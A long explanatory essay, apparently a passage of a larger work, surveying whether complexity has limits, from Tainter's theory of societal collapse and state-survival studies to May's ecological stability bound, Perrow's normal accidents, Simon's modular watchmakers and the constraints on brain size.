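The theory starts with a society creating something new to deal with a problem. The Maya, for example, built terraces and reservoirs to cope with droughts and a growing population. The people who plan, build and repair such works need food. Tainter counts all the grain, labour and money a society uses for this as energy. These demands also tend to be permanent. Sabin Roman (2023) explains in *Theories and Models* that societies rarely reform their old institutions from the ground up, and instead expand them or put new ones beside them.

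The benefits shrink because people use the best solutions first. The economist Ester Boserup had noticed that as a population grows, farmers get more food from each field by fertilising and irrigating it, but less for each hour of work. Tainter extended her observation to every kind of problem-solving.

The marginal return on complexity is the benefit of the latest addition compared with the resources it uses. For example, a kingdom might set up four government departments, one after another, each of which uses 10 units of grain a year. A drought would halve the benefit of every department, but each would still use 10 units.

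| Department added | Extra grain | Return per unit spent | Total surplus | Total surplus in a drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 50 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| Granaries | 30 | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| Roads | 15 | 1.5 | 65 | 17.5 |
| Border forts | 8 | 0.8 | 63 | 11.5 |

The border forts cost more than they bring in, which is easy to miss because the government as a whole still produces 103 units for a cost of 40. During a drought, the kingdom would be better off with two departments than with four. Tainter thought that people in a declining state face this choice on a much larger scale. After a shock, a simpler way of life takes fewer resources than repairing the old one, so they stop supporting the state. Almost any shock can have this effect, because the state already spends most of its resources maintaining old solutions.

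Falling returns alone are not enough to cause a collapse, because a sensible king would stop adding departments once they brought too little benefit, and would close some in a drought. The theory also requires that societies find it hard to stop adding complexity and even harder to remove it.

Tainter's best-known case is Rome. The early conquests were so profitable that citizens stopped paying taxes. As the empire grew, its army and administration became more expensive, and later wars, such as those against the Germanic tribes, cost more than they brought in. Eventually the empire spent more on maintaining itself than it collected. Its rulers reduced the value of the denarius, the silver coin, to stretch their money, and the empire gradually lost territory. Sabin Roman describes this as about 400 years of negative returns that ended in collapse.

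This fits the theory, but it does not show that Rome was too complex to govern, since the empire might have survived with more money. The eastern half had much the same institutions and lasted until 1453, so complexity alone cannot explain why the western half fell a thousand years earlier.

Tainter also collected evidence that returns fall in modern societies. By 1958, the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers as in 1946, and three times as much investment, to produce the same number of patent applications. A later example is drug research, which became about 100 times less efficient between 1950 and 2010. But a patent from 1958 may be worth more than one from 1946, and researchers who find one field exhausted can move to a new one where easy discoveries remain.

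Food is a more doubtful example. According to the summary of Tainter's book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, each advance from foraging to industrial farming meant that a given amount of food took more resources to obtain. That is hard to believe if the resource is human labour, since farms in rich countries now feed more people with far fewer workers than a century ago. But they also burn far more fuel, so the claim depends on whether one counts hours of work or energy.

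### A model society that runs out of workers

*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) turns Tainter's theory into a simulation. The simulated society has 400 nodes, each representing something like a family line, connected by random links that represent lasting social ties. Every node starts as a labourer. Some later become administrators, who produce nothing themselves but make the labourers linked to them more productive. A labourer gets the full benefit from a link to one administrator, and links to more add nothing.

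The society produces energy according to the formula

E = R(L + C^φ)

Here L is the number of uncoordinated labourers, C is the number of coordinated ones, and φ is slightly more than 1. R is the share of the normal harvest that survives a random shock. These shocks are usually small but occasionally severe. Whenever the society produces less energy than it needs, its best-connected coordinated labourer becomes an administrator.

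In one example, φ is 1.05 and the society needs one unit of energy per node. Without shocks or administrators, its 400 labourers produce exactly the 400 units it needs. If 20 of them became administrators and could coordinate all the others, the remaining 380 would produce about 511 units. With 100 administrators, the remaining 300 labourers would produce only 399. From then on, the society would fall short even in years without shocks, so it would turn another labourer into an administrator at every step. The simulation ends when everyone is an administrator and nobody produces anything.

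The society can avoid collapse if nodes sometimes switch roles at random. It usually survived for a very long time when the chance of switching at each step was above 0.25%. At 2%, slightly more than half the nodes were administrators, and the society produced about half the energy it needed. It counts as having survived only because the researchers defined collapse as zero output.

Schunck and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the model. Shocks add administrators automatically, but only random switching removes them. In a revised version with the same title and a different production formula, Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) wrote that without switching, collapse is "hardwired into the system". If the society could dismiss administrators whenever doing so increased output, it would return to a smaller administration and keep its workers.

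The researchers defend their assumption with Tainter's claim that past societies seldom solved problems by choosing to become simpler. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* lists three forces that keep a society as it is, which may explain why. Elites use their wealth to protect arrangements that benefit them, people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested a lot in, and it is hard to hold an opinion that most neighbours reject. These forces make simplification harder, but governments do sometimes close offices and abolish taxes.

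A different assumption can reverse the result. Schunck and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Guzmán and colleagues, in which premodern societies became less likely to collapse once they were complex and farmed intensively on a large enough scale. That model had warriors instead of administrators, and the food supply limited the number of warriors, so complexity could never require more resources than the society could support.

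### How long premodern states lasted

If costs accumulate as Tainter thought, states should become more fragile as they age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* using survival analysis, a method used in medicine and engineering to estimate how likely something is to end soon, given how long it has already lasted. The sample was 324 premodern states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

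The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers found similar patterns in Europe, in early American civilisations and among Chinese dynasties. At least for young states, this contradicts Anders Sandberg's impression that a civilisation's risk of collapse does not rise with age. States differ from companies, whose risk of dying becomes roughly constant after only a few years.

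A state's risk of collapse stops rising with age, unlike a person's risk of dying, which doubles every six or seven years by the university's figures. Few people live past 100, but some of the states in *The vulnerability of aging states* lasted for millennia. If every state kept adding complexity until it reached a level at which no state could function, the risk should keep rising. But the long-lived states may be the ones that simplified or reformed. Tim Lenton, one of the researchers, said some societies had survived crises and lived much longer, but had to "reinvent themselves in the process".

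The analysis relates a state's risk to its age, not to its complexity. Scheffer and colleagues list increasing complexity as one of four potential mechanisms, along with environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. All four could build up over two centuries, so the pattern does not support Tainter's explanation over the others.

A state can also end without collapsing in Tainter's sense, because a conquest or coup can replace the rulers and leave the administration in place. When the Qing dynasty took over from the Ming in China in 1644, it kept much of the existing system of government.

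### Size and record-keeping

Researchers can measure complexity more directly with Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his colleagues reduced 51 of these features to nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. Societies that scored high on one measure usually scored high on the others, and a single overall score accounted for about 77% of the variation between societies.

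In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used the same data, on 285 societies in 30 regions, to ask whether size and record-keeping grow together. They used a second score, which is high when a society's writing, texts and money are advanced for its size and low when they are less developed than its size would suggest. If size and record-keeping grew together, the second score would stay level as the overall score rose. On average, it fell, then rose, then fell again.

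The researchers concluded that societies first grow mainly in population and territory. At the Scale Threshold, this growth slows relative to improvements in writing, texts and money. After a second point, the Information Threshold, they again grow mainly in size. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC and the second around 2100 BC.

The Kansai region of Japan was close to the Information Threshold around AD 400 and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, along with a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's. Its dominant clan also considerably expanded the area it controlled during those two centuries.

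Of the six American regions in the sample, only Cuzco under the Inca crossed both thresholds. Cahokia, a large settlement on the Mississippi, came close to the first around 1200. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads kept most American societies from growing large enough to need writing. The Inca had camelids to carry goods and kept records on knotted cords called quipus.

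If this interpretation is right, the Scale Threshold limits how far a society can grow while it relies on speech and memory, which agrees with the research on scalar stress. Writing and money let it grow further. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the researchers identified the thresholds by looking at graphs and their sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. Societies beyond the second threshold may also look alike partly because they have reached the highest values that Seshat records.

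Critics have also disputed the statistical methods behind the overall score, and Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2018) defended the score in *Reply to Tosh et al*. *The two types of society* largely reproduced the earlier findings with a different method, but it also used Seshat data, so any errors in that data would affect both results.

Shin and colleagues measured complexity but did not test whether it causes collapse. They suggest that a society may stumble or collapse if its ability to handle information falls behind its size, but say the Seshat database was too small to check this. Such a society would have too little of one kind of complexity, and more clerks to handle information might save it. In Tainter's theory, by contrast, a society near collapse gains little from more clerks and still has to feed them.

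Medieval Poland may be an example of a state that was not complex enough. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes a new state that formed there in the tenth century, as the economy and land use intensified rapidly. Its elite failed to create and connect the political, economic and cultural networks it needed, and the young state collapsed.

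### Other explanations of collapse

Some researchers blame drought for the fall of the Maya and invasion for the end of the western Roman Empire. Tainter replied that complex societies exist largely to deal with such problems. They store food, organise labour and raise armies, and a shortage usually makes them more complex before it makes them collapse. Sabin Roman adds that Rome had survived barbarian attacks for centuries, so an attack cannot by itself explain why the empire fell when it did.

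This reply works only if the fatal shock was no worse than the earlier ones. The Aztecs had fought many wars before 1519, but never against an enemy with steel weapons, horses and smallpox. A drought can also last longer than any a society has prepared for. Tainter's theory is more useful when an ordinary shock destroys a society that had survived similar ones, but archaeologists often can't measure ancient shocks well enough to compare them.

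Another explanation is inequality. Luke Kemp, who worked on the survival analysis with Scheffer, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that elites who take more and more from people and land make a society brittle, so that war, disease or a change in climate can break it. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modelled a similar process in which factions either accept the existing order or rebel at a loss to themselves. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up, and the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they checked only how much the results depended on their assumptions.

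Critics of this explanation, including Sabin Roman, object that complex societies have always had class conflict, even in their best years. The objection is weaker against Lawson and Oak's model, because inequality can grow until an old conflict becomes dangerous. Kemp and Tainter differ over who benefits from complexity. If Kemp is right, a declining state could save itself by sharing its wealth more fairly, even if it kept every department, whereas if Tainter is right, fairer taxes would still have to pay for an administration that achieves too little.

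Turchin puts more weight on competition within the elite. As a population grows, more people want positions of power and wealth than the state can offer, and those who miss out may lead a rebellion. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses this mechanism in a simulation of Old World states. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The first states took about 500 years to run out of elite positions, but their successors took only about 200 because they began with larger populations.

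All of the largest empires in this simulation collapsed from within, because few neighbours were strong enough to conquer them first. Historians could therefore find that the biggest empires always failed internally even if size had done nothing to weaken them, so this pattern is not by itself evidence of a limit on size.

Some archaeologists doubt that many supposed collapses were failures. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* notes that a sharp break in the archaeological record may reflect a change in how people lived, without a large fall in population. People may lose faith in the old rituals and leaders, and their distrust can spread quickly. Families who abandoned their buildings may have gone on to live well a few valleys away.

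Tainter's definition partly allows for this, because it refers to a loss of political complexity, not to deaths. His theory predicts that some people will be better off afterwards, since they no longer have to support an expensive state. But if people simplified their society on purpose and it still met their needs, the change was not dysfunction.

### Whether the record shows a ceiling

The largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, an increase of seven orders of magnitude according to *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023). Modern states also have far more occupations and institutions than Rome had, so Rome's fall can be evidence of a limit only for societies with Rome's technology, institutions and resources.

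Tainter's theory does not require a fixed limit on complexity either. In his account, societies fail because complexity requires more energy than they can obtain, so a large new source of energy can keep a society going, at least for a while. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of *Social Sustainability, Past and Future*, Sander van der Leeuw (2019) argues that fossil fuels had this effect by removing the main constraint on introducing new inventions, which had been the energy needed to put them into use.

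Van der Leeuw thinks the main constraint today is information processing. Solving problems brings more people together, and larger groups create new problems. He argues that the unintended consequences of earlier decisions have now overwhelmed society's ability to process information. This constraint would be closer to a true limit, because more fuel would not help. But better ways of handling information have raised such limits before, if Shin and colleagues are right about writing and money.

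Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, suggests that societal complexity may already be near its peak. He chose 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence, and assumed that they were equally important. He estimated how much complexity each one added from the time until the next, with a shorter gap meaning a larger addition. The industrial revolution came 103 years before the next milestone on his list and the internet came 28 years before the next, so the internet counts for almost four times as much. A bell-shaped curve fits the first 13 milestones closely and peaks at about the present.

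The close fit is weak evidence, because Modis chose the milestones and people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A different list would change the gaps and the peak. His graph also plots the complexity each milestone adds, so even if that amount peaks now, total complexity will keep growing, only more slowly.

Past societies are a better guide to the effects of size and variety than to those of interdependence. Carmel finds that connections within political units have increased rapidly over the last few centuries, especially over the last few decades. Ancient states didn't depend on power grids or on payments that cross a continent in seconds, so we can't learn from their history how long such a tightly connected society can last.

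## How tightly linked parts make large systems unstable

Researchers have studied interdependence mostly through mathematical models and recent accidents. Much of this work is about whether a system is stable, meaning that it returns to balance after a small disturbance. Suppose a lake usually holds about 1,000 pike, and a cold spring kills 20 of them. If their number climbs back to 1,000, the balance is stable. If the loss sets off changes in other species that kill still more pike, the balance is unstable and won't last long, because small disturbances happen all the time.

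A system that loses its balance can still function. The lake may settle into a new balance with fewer pike and more perch. But an ecosystem can also lose some of its species when it becomes unstable, as Allesina and Tang (2011) note in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*.

### May's limit

In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May showed that ecosystems with many species and many links are less stable than simple ones if the links are random. Ecologists had previously believed that complex ecosystems were more stable.

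May's system has S parts, such as the species in a lake. Each part corrects itself at a rate *d*. If *d* is 1, a part with no links would get about 63% of the way back to balance in one unit of time. Each part affects any other with probability C, so C is the fraction of possible links that exist. The strength of a link is a random number, positive if an increase in one part pushes the other up and negative if it pushes the other down. These strengths average zero, and σ is their standard deviation, or roughly the strength of a typical link.

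When S is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < *d*

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than *d*.

SC is the average number of links through which other parts affect a given part. Some of these links push that part up and others push it down, so they partly cancel, and their combined push grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred links together push about ten times as hard as one. Once the combined push is stronger than the self-correction, some disturbances grow as they travel around the system.

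The table shows how strong links can be when *d* is 1.

| Parts (S) | Share of possible links (C) | Links per part (SC) | Highest stable σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.32 |

If 10% of possible links exist, a system of 100 parts can tolerate σ up to about 0.32, but a system of 1,000 parts can tolerate only 0.1. The larger system is more fragile because each part has about 100 links instead of ten. If each part keeps about ten links as the system grows, the limit stays near 0.32, even with a million parts.

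May's result therefore limits how interdependent a system can be rather than how large it can grow. This is closer to an absolute limit than Tainter's falling returns, because the formula has no term for resources. Extra food would make the lake more stable only if it weakened the links between species or helped each species recover on its own.

### When links are not random

Many real ecosystems have large numbers of species and links, which the Allesina Lab considers hard to reconcile with May's result. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that species don't affect each other at random. For example, if foxes eat rabbits, having more rabbits helps the foxes, while having more foxes harms the rabbits.

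Allesina and Tang worked out how such pairs change the limit. When σ is 0.5, C is 0.1 and *d* is 1, a system with random links becomes unstable at 40 species. If every link joins a predator to its prey, it becomes unstable only at 304. If each pair of linked species either help each other or compete, with equal probability, it becomes unstable at 15.

Predators and prey stabilise each other because they have opposite effects on each other. More rabbits lead to more foxes, which eat the extra rabbits. Two species that help each other amplify disturbances, since an increase in one raises the other, which raises the first again. Competition also amplifies disturbances, because a species that grows in number weakens its rival and can then grow further.

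*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of this research, gives a more general condition:

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < *d*

Here ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair. It is zero in May's system and negative for predators and prey. If ρ is −0.9, the left side is a tenth of what it would be in May's system, so a system with the same σ and C could have 100 times as many parts. As ρ approaches −1, the limit disappears. Allesina and Tang similarly concluded in the published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that stable predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large if each pair is tightly coupled. A strong link may therefore help keep a system stable if it counteracts disturbances.

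If every link is helpful, none of the pushes cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of links. With 100 species and about ten links each, the highest stable σ falls from 0.32 to about 0.13.

In simulations, food webs with a realistic structure were less stable than random arrangements of predators and prey. With one set of values, random predator–prey systems could have 482 species before most of them became unstable, while systems linked as in a common model of food webs could have only 202. The comparison kept the typical link strength the same, but in nature, species that eat many kinds of prey tend to depend less on each, so real food webs may be more stable than the simulated ones.

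Allesina and Tang point out that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, not only to ecosystems. A researcher applying them to a company or a brain still has to measure the links between the parts and show that each part would be stable by itself.

### Economies that run out of slack

Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, applied a similar argument to firms that buy from each other. In a simple version of their model, each firm needs J units from each of *c* suppliers to make *z* units of its own product per round. It also sells to *c* other firms, which together use J*c* units of its output. This leaves *z* − J*c* units for households, so the economy can function only if *z* is greater than J*c*.

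Suppose each firm makes ten units and needs one unit from each of eight suppliers. Households then get two units of every product. If products become more elaborate and need ten inputs each, households get nothing. With eleven inputs, the firms can't supply each other. As in May's result, the limit depends on the number of links per part, so the number of firms doesn't matter if each keeps the same number of suppliers.

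An economy close to this limit is very sensitive to small losses. A 1% fall in productivity reduces what households receive by 5% if firms use eight of every ten units, and by half if firms use 9.8 of every ten.

Moran and Bouchaud also simulated 1,500 firms near the limit and slightly lowered the productivity of one. Sometimes this had little effect. When the firms had similar productivity, any damage that spread brought down nearly all of them. When productivity varied widely, some failures stayed small and others spread through much of the economy.

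They suspect that real economies repeatedly drift towards the limit. New products need more inputs, and firms drop spare suppliers to save money. Higher profit margins have the same effect in the model as lower productivity. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, a shortage of a few seemingly unimportant components severely affected carmakers, which had come to depend on single suppliers.

The model makes this drift plausible but doesn't show that any country is near the limit. Firms in the model cannot look for new suppliers, and the model describes only whether an equilibrium exists, not how an economy behaves during a crisis. Moran and Bouchaud wanted to add realistic behaviour over time before fitting the model to data.

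Firms can also avoid the limit by using substitutes. A bakery that runs short of butter can use margarine, but a carmaker that runs short of brake sensors can't use extra steel instead. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review of research on unstable economies, any network of firms has a workable equilibrium under the standard assumption that inputs are easy to replace. The danger therefore depends on both how many suppliers each firm has and how easily it can replace them.

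### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents are unavoidable in certain technologies, even if everyone does their job properly. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, he attributes them to interactive complexity combined with tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if failures in different parts can combine in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can stop it, because the process allows no delays and has few spare parts or alternative methods.

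A dam is tightly coupled but not interactively complex. A crack can quickly destroy it, but engineers understand why. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in unpredictable ways, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher, and a committee can reverse a bad decision. Perrow considered nuclear power plants both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

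Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A newly installed safety device failed, along with three other things that had failed before. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made the situation worse. More than half of the reactor's core melted. Perrow believed all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

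Extra safeguards don't always solve this problem. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that they make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. Operators also face conflicting demands. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and coordinate a fast response, but interactive complexity requires local control, because the people closest to an unexpected failure are the most likely to understand it. Perrow found no clear way to provide both kinds of control without an expensive redesign.

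Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, disagreed with this pessimism. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The crews performed very well, even though they were young and mostly inexperienced, half of the officers left each year, and each carrier had to rebuild its working organisation from scratch about every 18 months. Other researchers in this field credited such results to training, attention to small problems, and letting the most experienced person decide, whatever their rank.

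*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both Perrow's theory of normal accidents and the theory of high reliability organizations. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and commercial flights rarely crashed. Mining, which he considered much less complex, had a long history of deadly accidents. Perrow had also admitted that he might have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed. If he did, the accident rates of those systems can't confirm his theory.

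High-reliability researchers had used air traffic control as an example of a tightly coupled system that people run safely. Leveson and colleagues replied that it is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and spaced aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This suggests that good design explains some of the success that others had attributed to good organisation.

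Leveson and colleagues agreed with Perrow that backups have limited value. The space shuttle Challenger had a second seal in case the first one failed, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. The backup had also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. Engineers can often remove a hazard altogether instead, which may make a system simpler.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because critics find its definitions imprecise and say it gives no criteria for measuring complexity, as Sammarco (2005) notes in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American oil refineries over five years and found a significant relationship between their reliability and the resources available to them. If better-resourced refineries are more reliable, as the theory would suggest, part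 of the risk comes from a lack of spare resources rather than from a limit on complexity.

Perrow's theory allows for complex systems that keep working despite accidents. He considered unavoidable accidents rare, and thought that Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of Challenger resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. An airline network that has a crash every few years still carries passengers. The theory is more worrying for systems in which one accident could be catastrophic, and Perrow thought that people should abandon, shrink or completely redesign some of them.

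### Simon's watchmakers

A common way to make a large system more robust is to build it from modules. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained the advantage with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When the telephone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on.

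Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. He therefore has to start about 23,000 times for each watch he finishes. An average attempt lasts about 100 parts, so he adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch.

Hora must complete 111 units for each watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. He finishes each unit at the first attempt about 90% of the time. Counting lost work, he needs about 10.6 additions per unit, or roughly 1,170 per watch.

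Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon estimated 4,000 times, because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, although most reach all ten.

Hora's advantage grows quickly with size. Compared with a 1,000-part watch, a 2,000-part watch would take Hora about twice as long to make, but it would take Tempus about 23,000 times as long. Working faster would hardly help Tempus, but using Hora's method would remove the problem. The advantage is much smaller when interruptions are rare. If the chance of an interruption were 0.1% per part, Tempus would need only about 1.5 times as long as Hora to make a 1,000-part watch.

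Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may take days to reach the same temperature. Over a few hours, the rooms have almost no effect on each other. Over several days, they affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how those temperatures will change.

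Near-decomposability also raises May's limit. The system of 1,000 parts with 100 links each can tolerate a σ of only 0.1. If an engineer divides it into ten modules of 100 parts and removes every link between modules, each part keeps about ten links and the bound rises to 0.32. Restoring the other 90 links per part at a strength of 0.01 would then barely change the bound. The modules could still exchange information, but a disturbance in one would have little effect on the rest.

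### What modularity costs

Dividing a system into modules often makes it less efficient. A chemical plant can save fuel by using waste heat from one process to run another, but a fault in the first process may then disrupt the second. Perrow wrote that Canadian nuclear reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Leveson and colleagues add that a loosely coupled design may be too inefficient to do its job. If every safe design has this problem, people must either accept a fragile system or go without one.

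Separate modules can also affect each other through a part they all connect to. *Instabilities in large economies* (2014) describes a model economy that could become unstable even if firms bought nothing from each other. The firms all sold to the same households, so a change in one firm's prices affected how much people could spend elsewhere. Simon had already named consumption as an exception to his claim that economies are nearly decomposable. Similarly, a memory shared by separate teams of AI agents could spread one team's error to all the others.

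Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He thought they were common in nature because systems with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve. But that doesn't guarantee that people can divide every task this way.

He illustrated the difference with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. If each dial clicks at the right setting, a burglar can solve them one at a time and needs about 500 attempts on average. If the dials are silent, she has to find all ten settings together, which takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. Giving each dial to a different burglar wouldn't make the task modular, because none of them could tell when their own dial was right.

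## Whether brains trade intelligence against mental stability

Large brains consist of many modules, partly because they have no room to connect every neuron directly to every other. A larger brain could hold more memories and skills, but it would need more energy and longer connections. Some researchers also suspect that the human brain became more prone to mental illness as it became more intelligent. If they are right, mental illness may be the closest thing to a limit on a mind's complexity that anyone has observed.

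### What limits the size of a brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Communication takes four-fifths of the cortex's energy. The brain's energy use depends less on how many neurons it has than on what they do. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has roughly 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*.

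Energy is probably not the first limit on brain growth. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites calculations that the human brain could grow to at least ten times its present size before heat and energy alone stopped it, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply and cool it.

Wiring is a more serious problem. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and the long axons form the brain's white matter. Hofman's figures imply that a primate brain with twice the volume of another has about 2.4 times as much white matter. White matter takes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman estimates that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³, roughly twice the size of a human's.

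Longer connections are also slower, unless the axons get thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its connections would be twice as long. To keep delays the same, signals would have to travel twice as fast, which would require axons about four times as wide. Each axon would then take up about 32 times as much space, in a brain with only eight times the volume. In real animals, axons thicken as brains get larger, but not enough to prevent longer delays.

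Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in its surface. Heat can open a channel at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

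Hofman concludes that a human-type brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present human volume. In his model, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. The space left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brainstem, peaks near that size and then shrinks. At about 8,750 cm³ no space is left, which would be an absolute limit for this design because an animal can't breathe without a brainstem. Using a different model, Peter Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the best size is about twice the present volume and that the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the best possible level.

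These figures are rough because Hofman extended trends in primate anatomy to brains larger than any primate has and inferred processing capacity from volumes. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who worked on the noise in thin axons, told Scientific American that he doubted brain function had a hard limit. He expected diminishing returns, so the limit would be an optimum size.

A different design can also move the limit. Most mammals' neurons get larger as their brains do, but most primate neurons stay small. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, while the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. Larger brains also tend to have more specialised areas with fewer direct connections between them. But in a study of 29 healthy people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to keep several things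 in mind at once.

None of these limits is a reason to expect madness. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and signals take longer to cross it, but elephants still find food, raise their young and learn from experience. Hofman suggests that very large primate brains would be worse at integrating information. Parts of such a brain might conceivably work against each other, but his model predicts only a loss of processing power.

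### Why evolution has not made people smarter

Some psychologists have argued from evolution that a stronger mental ability is not always better. Researchers have found small molecular changes that improve memory in laboratory animals, but these changes don't seem to exist in wild populations. If they had only benefits, natural selection would probably have spread them long ago, so their absence suggests that better memory also has disadvantages.

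A change that improves someone's performance on a task may also worsen it on the same task. Suppose a woman is picking berries and takes five minutes to walk from one bush to the next. After *t* minutes at a bush, she has picked a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, so she picks quickly at first and then slows down. If she stays for three minutes at each bush, she collects about 6.3 bushes' worth of berries an hour. If she leaves after one minute, she collects 4.5, because she spends most of her time walking. If she stays for ten minutes, she collects only 4.0, because she spends most of her time looking for the last few berries. A drug that made her more persistent could therefore help her if she usually left too early and harm her if she already left at the right time.

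Drugs that improve concentration seem to help mainly people who start with lower ability. In one experiment, modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were poor at finding a word that links several others, but made people who were good at it do worse.

Improving one ability can also harm another. High doses of caffeine make people more alert, but also more anxious and less able to control fine movements. Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for years, had a memory with no obvious limit but was bad at recognising faces. He remembered every change of expression, so a face looked different to him each time he saw it. People with unusually good working memory often fail to notice when someone says their name in a background conversation, perhaps because they are better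 at ignoring distractions.

One weakness of this argument is that natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children in the conditions of the time, and some of those conditions have changed. For example, a wider pelvis would make it easier to give birth to babies with large heads but make walking less efficient, and surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. Hofman doubts that birth was ever a firm limit on the adult brain, since a child's brain can keep growing afterwards.

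Food was another constraint. Great apes have to spend up to eight hours a day foraging to feed brains with fewer than half as many neurons as a human's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed larger brains only once they learned to cook, because cooking releases more calories from food. Most people in rich countries now have more food than they need, so they might be able to support an ability that once required too many calories.

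Evolution also can only modify brains that already exist, so it may never have tried a design that would improve both memory and face recognition. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for side effects in a new drug, but a weak reason to think that every more intelligent mind must be worse at something. The side effects in these examples are mostly ordinary losses of performance, not lasting dysfunction.

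### The cliff-edge model

In *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia* (Nesse, 2004), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed how selection for better mental abilities could cause severe illness. Some traits bring increasing advantages up to a point, beyond which the system fails. His favourite example, which he repeats in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, is the cannon bone in a racehorse's leg. Breeders selected for speed, which made the bone longer, thinner and lighter, until it was so fragile that some horses broke it while racing.

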